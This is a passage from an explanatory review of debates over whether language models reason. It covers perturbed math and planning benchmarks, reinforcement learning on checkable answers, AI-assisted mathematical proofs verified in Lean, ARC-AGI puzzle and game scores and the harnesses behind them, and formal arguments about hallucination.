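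A user had chosen this picture to share, and both the horse and the cycling pelican were well-known tests by then. But the full stack was probably new, and it contains three unusual relationships, one more than the combinations that DALL-E 3 mostly failed. Running Fu and colleagues' swapped and combined descriptions on the 2026 model would be a much better test. If the gap between ordinary and swapped scenes had closed, it would be hard to argue that developers had fixed only the published examples.

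## Reasoning and mathematics in language models

Researchers often test reasoning the way they test image composition, by changing a known problem and checking whether the model still gets it right. A model that has learned a method should handle new names and numbers, while one that relies on similar problems in its training data may not. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups ran such tests and concluded that LLMs mostly match patterns and do not reason. LLMs have since solved major open problems in mathematics, and people disagree about what this means for that conclusion.

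### School problems with changed details

GSM8K, a popular benchmark, contains more than 8,000 school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added detail that looks relevant but isn't.

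In one problem with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
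|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. Their tests that changed only the names and numbers in questions are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score barely moved, and the team concedes that the drops are not significant under a statistical test its critics prefer. Scores fell much more when the questions included irrelevant details, and seeing eight worked versions of the same question first did not help several models. But the stronger models lost far less, as would be expected if current methods are maturing. Compared with the versions that had only new names and numbers, adding an irrelevant detail lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 63 points, GPT-4o's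 by 32 and o1-preview's by 15.

### Planning with disguised words

Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, has long argued that LLMs cannot plan. He and colleagues including Karthik Valmeekam developed the benchmark PlanBench. In its best-known problems, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and software checks the plan. A disguised version keeps the logic but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome".

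In their 2024 tests, the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6% of the 600 normal problems, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Since only the words had changed, this is good evidence that the models depended on familiar language. OpenAI's o1-preview then solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of longer problems that need 20 to 40 moves. A conventional planning program solves all of these problems in a fraction of a second.

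### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple team applied the idea to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger, and software checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for *n* disks. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

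Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond some size both kinds scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started writing less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

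*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days. It objected that the tests did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 15 disks needs about 330,000 tokens, five times the output limit, so no model could have passed, however well it understood the puzzle. Several models got the same problem right when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

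The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all get across. The original test included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental set-up. They described the problem as an "agentic gap", meaning that the models had no tools. Shojaee and colleagues replied that allowing tools would defeat the purpose, like letting students use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They have a point about the short program, since many textbooks contain the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have remembered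 it.

A revised version of the paper omits the impossible crossings and all cases with more than 12 disks. Most of the main finding still holds without them. Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes only 255 moves, well within the limit, but the first mistake typically came around move 40. Most models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Small random slips do not fully explain the failures either. If a model had the same chance of a mistake at every move, and half of its attempts at eight disks went wrong by move 40, it would get each move right about 98.3% of the time. It would then solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. This rough calculation suggests that the models made more mistakes per move as the puzzles grew, which someone following a fixed method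 should not do.

The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long exact procedures, but that is far from a fundamental barrier. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so he was apparently not relying on a full rerun.

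### How training on checkable answers works

Reasoning models begin as ordinary LLMs. Their developers then train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results or programming tasks with tests. In a common version of this training, similar to the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model attempts each problem several times.

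Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and reaches the right answer twice. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as splitting a problem into cases or going back to check a result, become more common.

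If all eight attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already sometimes succeeds. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) describes this kind of reward as more of a filter than a teacher, because it only separates passes from failures and doesn't identify the mistake. Zhao notes that the successful reasoning models all build on pretrained ones.

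This raises the question of how much the training adds. If an ordinary model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. Shojaee and colleagues found that on one set of competition problems, ordinary models given many attempts did about as well as reasoning models using the same number of tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder and newer problems, either because the training had given them new abilities or because the older problems had leaked into the training data.

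The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it also reinforces any useless steps in a successful attempt. This may explain some odd findings that Quanta Magazine describes. In one study of open reasoning models, 30 to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answer. After Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. The written steps are evidently a poor record of how a model reaches its answer. The model could still have a method, however, if the useful computation happens inside the network.

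### From school competitions to open problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school students. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 research problems.

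In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that one of these was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and that he had not necessarily expected to see another solved in his lifetime. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

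On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results from many areas of mathematics. OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which reported a smaller count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

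### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Many mathematicians regarded the hypothesis as the most important open problem in their field. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of prime numbers. If each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, the number of primes up to *n* should be close to the sum of these probabilities. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *n*. Up to one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes and the estimate is about 78,627, so the error is about 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

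Alpöge had worked on the problem with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. He wrote that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted a solution around 2035.

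The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof would leave for an expert to fill in. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement:

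- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had checked it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof does not exploit a bug in the kernel. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

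Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Parrots, and proofs that nobody understands

Aaronson's title was a joke at the expense of critics of language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random. Some readers missed the irony and complained that Aaronson was insulting the models, so he added a note to explain it.

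The original phrase described how the models of the time learned, and newer models still produce text by choosing likely tokens. But the phrase also suggests that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, which is no longer tenable because Claude's proof was not in its training data. A defender of the phrase could still say that the model doesn't know what a prime number is, but that would no longer rule out much of what people might want it to do.

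The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians have a reason to believe the result without relying on someone else's word. Alpöge released no readable paper. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

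Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts, similarly says that he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. By contrast, an older definition of proof doesn't require anyone to understand it. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians liked to cite this definition as the reason their subject deals in objective truth, although they hardly ever wrote proofs that way.

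De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than a guarantee that a statement is true. But their argument is about the purpose of a proof, and it doesn't show whether Claude reasoned its way to this one. The proof may also become readable. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still assumes thirteen unproved hypotheses, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

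### Credit to the proof checker

Gary Marcus (2023) claimed in the subtitle of *Math is hard* that LLMs "still don't truly understand multiplication", no matter how much data people train them on. He was criticising a study in which a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples still made mistakes when multiplying large numbers.

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean and Mathlib, which he classed as symbolic AI. On this reading, the proof is a success for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Marcus compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, a remarkable feat that did not generalise to much else. He doubted the result would carry over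 to medicine, business or robotics, since few fields have anything like Lean.

Alpöge's own account confirms that human guidance mattered for this proof. It seems to have mattered much less for the October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Deep Blue comparison is also a little strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and answer everyday questions.

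Lean's role is harder to assess. It can only reject a faulty proof, not come up with one, but probably no one could keep 17 million lines free of mistakes without it. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that weren't checked in Lean, but none that were. But models have also done serious mathematics without it. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had helped with the Erdős conjecture, he answered that the model reasons as a person would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". The 2025 Olympiad models also wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A proof checker makes an AI's mathematics much more trustworthy, but the neurosymbolic reading doesn't explain where the ideas come from.

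Kambhampati spoke to Quanta Magazine in the summer of 2026, after the Erdős result but before the Riemann proof. "We are in wondrous times", he said. He agreed that the best systems work partly because outside software checks the model's output, but he was mainly interested in models that work alone. He hypothesizes that they perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps a model writes out are more like mumbling to jog one's memory than a record of its thought, and they make it likelier that the model will produce a plausible solution that something else can then verify.

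This view fits the evidence that the content of the written steps often doesn't matter. It could also explain why models have improved most in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. But "approximate" is vague enough to describe almost any success. If models can settle problems that defeated experts for decades by retrieving and combining pieces of known mathematics, it is hard to say what they lack by not reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute answers that, in practice, people need to be able to trust a model's answers in areas where nobody can easily check them.

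### An old method or a new one

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their results suggested more training data would not improve reasoning. A structural critic can say they were right, because the big improvements came from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This rewards an LLM for being correct, even if nobody has ever written anything similar, whereas imitating text only teaches it what people tend to write next.

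But the same team had also tested o1-preview, which already had this kind of training, and concluded that it shared the other models' limitations. Shojaee and colleagues tested only reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, and suggested that both might face fundamental barriers. As far as outsiders can tell, the models of 2026 are still LLMs of the same general type, which write out steps and learn from rewards. Kambhampati says that there is "no extra magic" in reasoning models beyond more specific training. The claim that imitating text would not be enough has therefore held up fairly well, but the broader claim that LLMs cannot reason has not.

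There is also evidence that current methods are maturing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning steps of mathematics problems and had 13 models of very different sizes finish the solutions. An arithmetic mistake lowered the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, but did much less harm to large ones. Unit-conversion mistakes remained a problem at every size.

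How far this progress will spread depends on how many tasks a machine can check. Zhao argues that the feedback a task provides predicts progress better than any property of the model. He ranks tasks by this feedback, with formal proofs at the top because a computer can verify every one. Program testing is one level lower because tests can find errors but can't prove that a program is correct. Marcus similarly says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

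The boundary can move, however. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Medicine and business are less promising for this approach, since nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a treatment to work or a contract to be fair.

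### Where limits still show

In August 2026 Gowers tried to work out what kinds of mathematics LLMs were good at. He noticed that nearly all of their most famous successes were counterexamples, which are objects that break a conjectured rule. He also reasoned that LLMs could not yet be better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that if they were, there would be "much more of a flood of results".

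Both observations were soon out of date, as Gowers had expected. The flood came in October, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a theorem rather than a counterexample. Gowers may still be right that models are weaker at some parts of mathematics, but no one has yet clearly identified those parts. If a weakness of this kind can disappear within three months, critics need a specific reason to call it structural.

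Language models are still weak at explaining proofs. Even with Claude's help, Alpöge released no readable account of the Riemann proof. In a joking post that Landymore quotes, he later wrote that he couldn't produce "anything readable anyway" and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

This fits Marcus and Zhao's argument about feedback, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a person could follow it. The weakness may not last, though. Within five days of the announcement, Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer.

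## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to test new learning

LLMs are trained on a large share of the world's mathematics, which surely helps them with new problems. François Chollet, the creator of Keras, wanted a test in which earlier knowledge would help as little as possible. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI. A second version followed in 2025 and a third in 2026. By November 2026 the best LLM scored above 95% on all three versions, and people still disagree about whether this refutes the argument behind the test.

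### Skill and intelligence

Chollet made that argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so a chess program's strength is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar game. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to The Decoder, he has since compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

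The definition has a mathematical form, which simplifies to:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond what the system has met before. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it gets from practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is more of a guide to designing tests than something to compute.

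If he is right, scaling on known tasks is not enough. More training data raises a model's skill, but it also adds to its experience, so the model could become more skilled without getting any better at learning. However, training on enough different tasks might itself teach a model to learn quickly, and the definition doesn't rule this out. The definition may also be too narrow. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, one speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

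### One puzzle, and how people do

Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output. The same rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The rules are meant to require only very basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object.

A simplified version of one of the original puzzles has green cells on a black background. In the first example, the green cells form a closed ring, and the black cells inside it turn yellow in the output. In the second, the ring has a gap and nothing changes. The third has two closed rings of different shapes and a stray green line. The cells inside both rings turn yellow, and the line does not change. The new grid contains a large closed rectangle, a horseshoe and a small closed ring.

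The correct output has yellow inside the rectangle and the small ring, with everything else unchanged. A single wrong cell counts as a failure. Most people see the coloring rule at once, although it depends on the whole outline, as does recognizing the connected figures that small perceptrons could not recognize.

The full set is a little harder than "easy for humans" suggests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* collects the evidence. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but nobody has explained how they were chosen. In an independent study, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set. For version 2, the designers kept a puzzle if at least two of the about nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. A human score of 100% on that version is therefore a group's combined result, and an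 average person would score lower.

### The scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs yearly competitions and tests commercial models on puzzles it has not published.

| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% | – |
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 1 | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 5% | – |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 1 | 55.5% | – |
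| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 1 | 75.7% | about $20, later revised to $200 |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computation | 1 | 87.5% | thousands of dollars |
| 2025 | o3 | 2 | 1–2% | – |
| Late 2025 | Competition winner | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 3 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 2 | 92.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 3 | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.2% | – |
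| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | $26,098 or $18,817 for the whole test |

In the latest results on ARC Prize's *Results* page, from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads with 98.5% on version 1, 95.8% on version 2 and 100% on version 3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found systems of similar accuracy whose costs differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

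Competition entries, which have to run offline on modest hardware, have improved just as sharply. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the grand prize target of 85% on version 2 in December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% a year earlier.

### What Chollet made of o3

Before o3, Chollet was one of the sharpest critics of LLMs and doubted that scaling them would solve ARC. In 2024 he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, describes as a criticism of the industry's fixation on LLMs.

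He changed part of his view as soon as the o3 results came in. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, he credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

This was a real concession, though he soon limited it. In a later comment on Willison's site, he calls version 1 "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". Failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt, so passing it showed only that a system had some ability to adapt. He also narrowed his criticism. The abstract of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." This claim concerns one stage of training, and o3's success does not contradict it.

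Early results on the second version supported his view. Its puzzles require the solver to combine several rules, and The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 0%. But by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 consists of small games. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to try things, work out what changes and guess what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take when playing for the first time, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, defines beating them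 as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. It reports that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and that on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

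People were much cheaper, though. They earned about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts.

Astra's two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both changes in July. The gap between the scores led to The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

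That headline is only partly right. In a Hacker News discussion, intenex quotes an estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would have scored around 30% with the improved harness, so most of the gain to 99.9% came from the newer model. The improved harness also seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. But scores from the two harnesses should not be mixed, and ARC Prize's main results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% without specifying the harness.

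### Training, search and time to think

Whether these scores count as a success for the original method depends on what produced them.

OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles intended for training, though most people need no such practice. Later models were probably trained on far more ARC data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a kind of overfitting in which a model does well on new puzzles because its training covered the surrounding domain thoroughly. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into ARC's colours, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours.

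Skill at the puzzles also does not guarantee skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on the version 2 puzzles, 83.9% and 81.7%, but on the version 3 games they score 72.44% and 2.55%. Different harnesses could explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Inkling's result is what one would expect from Chollet's argument if a system had plenty of skill and little ability to learn, though Sonnet's result shows that not all LLMs are like that.

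*Program search* was the first approach that worked at all. The 2020 winner's software combined hand-written operations, such as cropping or rotating a grid, and kept any combination that reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5% on the foundation's own puzzles. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so most of the difference came from the search.

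Search can solve some of the puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's search program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on version 2's public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combining it with the neural network that won in 2025 brought the score to 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two methods evidently solved some different puzzles.

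Zeng and colleagues applied a similar idea to the games in July 2026. Their software had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard harness. The team reran games that went badly and kept the better result, which raised the score, but by far less than 80 points. The low score in the standard harness was therefore partly due to how people were using the model.

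Astra kept track of the games in an algebraic shorthand that it invented during play, recording positions, rules and planned moves. ARC Prize saw this in runs where the model had no code interpreter. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic models of the world, calls the shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating", but warns that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He has a good case that symbols are useful, but if a neural network can produce the symbols it needs, engineers may not have to build a symbolic component into it.

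The last ingredient is computation during the test. Several of the best entries in 2024 continued training their network on each new puzzle. If a puzzle has three examples, a program can hide one and train the network to predict it from the other two, then repeat this with each of the others. Rotating the grids and swapping the colours turns these few exercises into hundreds. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in broadly this way, using only ARC puzzles. The entire run cost 67 cents. The model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

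Newer systems can adapt without changing their weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that tests guesses about a game and saves confirmed rules in files. It does not train on the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for version 3. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

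So the narrow form of Chollet's prediction has held up well, since models that had only learned to predict text did badly on ARC and making them larger helped little. The broader doubt about LLMs has not held up well, because LLMs with reasoning training and time to experiment now do what he designed the test to measure. One part of his definition remains untested, because Version 3 counts the actions a model takes inside a game but not the enormous experience it had before. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar games Astra practised on. If it practised on thousands, it was less efficient than its action count suggests.

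### New test or moved goalposts

The record does not fit very well with some observers' view that each new version moves the goalposts because a machine was about to solve the old one. By the end of 2025 the foundation was already building version 3, while the best competition entry on version 2 had scored 24%. When it launched version 3, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what Chollet wrote in 2019.

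Chollet answers that the tests track a remaining gap. As long as people can easily make tasks that ordinary people solve and machines don't, he argues, machines still lack something. This is reasonable, but when designers look for tasks that current models fail, a low score at launch is not evidence that the failure is structural. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

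The length of each gap is more informative. Models took five years to pass 85% on the first version, at most fifteen months on the second and just over five months on the third. Chollet had expected the third to last about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. He wrote in the Hacker News discussion that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the new models would challenge opinions people had formed from older ones. Companies may well have targeted the third version, so the shrinking gaps do not prove that models are learning more generally, but they do make it risky to call the next failure permanent.

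For version 4, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people don't find either easy. If the next test measures them, it may still be useful, but Chollet could no longer defend it by pointing to simple tasks that people can do and machines can't.

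## False statements and inconsistent answers

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has received a confident answer that was wrong. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

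A *hallucination* is a fluent, plausible statement that is false. Lawyers in one American case had to pay $5,000 for citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented.

The birthday answers were also inconsistent, which is a separate fault, since a model can give the same wrong date every time. A model that is right on some tries probably has the information or skill but fails to use it reliably, while one that is always wrong is more likely to lack it.

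Some errors have a specific cause that developers can remove. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it gave an answer of 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and reliably counted one D. The formal arguments about hallucination concern errors that may be harder to remove.

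### A proof that applies to every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the most sweeping argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could work out. In this world, a model hallucinates if it always gets at least one question wrong, however much it trains.

The proof starts with a numbered list of models, for example all those that answer within a certain time, at every stage of their training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof has each correct answer differ from those of all models up to that question's number,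 so the answer to question 100 differs from those of the first 100 models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, whatever the architecture or training data. This goes further than their proof, which uses correct answers chosen specifically to contradict the models. Real questions may not have such answers. They also list real problems that no program can always solve, such as deciding whether one statement in formal logic follows from another, but a model can decline to answer those. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with the correct answer.

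The proof also doesn't establish how often errors happen. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply in its title. So the proof shows that errors are inevitable only in a weak sense, and only for a model that answers. It applies equally to any other program that learns from examples, so it is a poor reason to replace neural networks.

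### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often calibrated models make errors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for every other percentage. Pretraining pushes language models toward calibration because probabilities that match real frequencies lower the loss.

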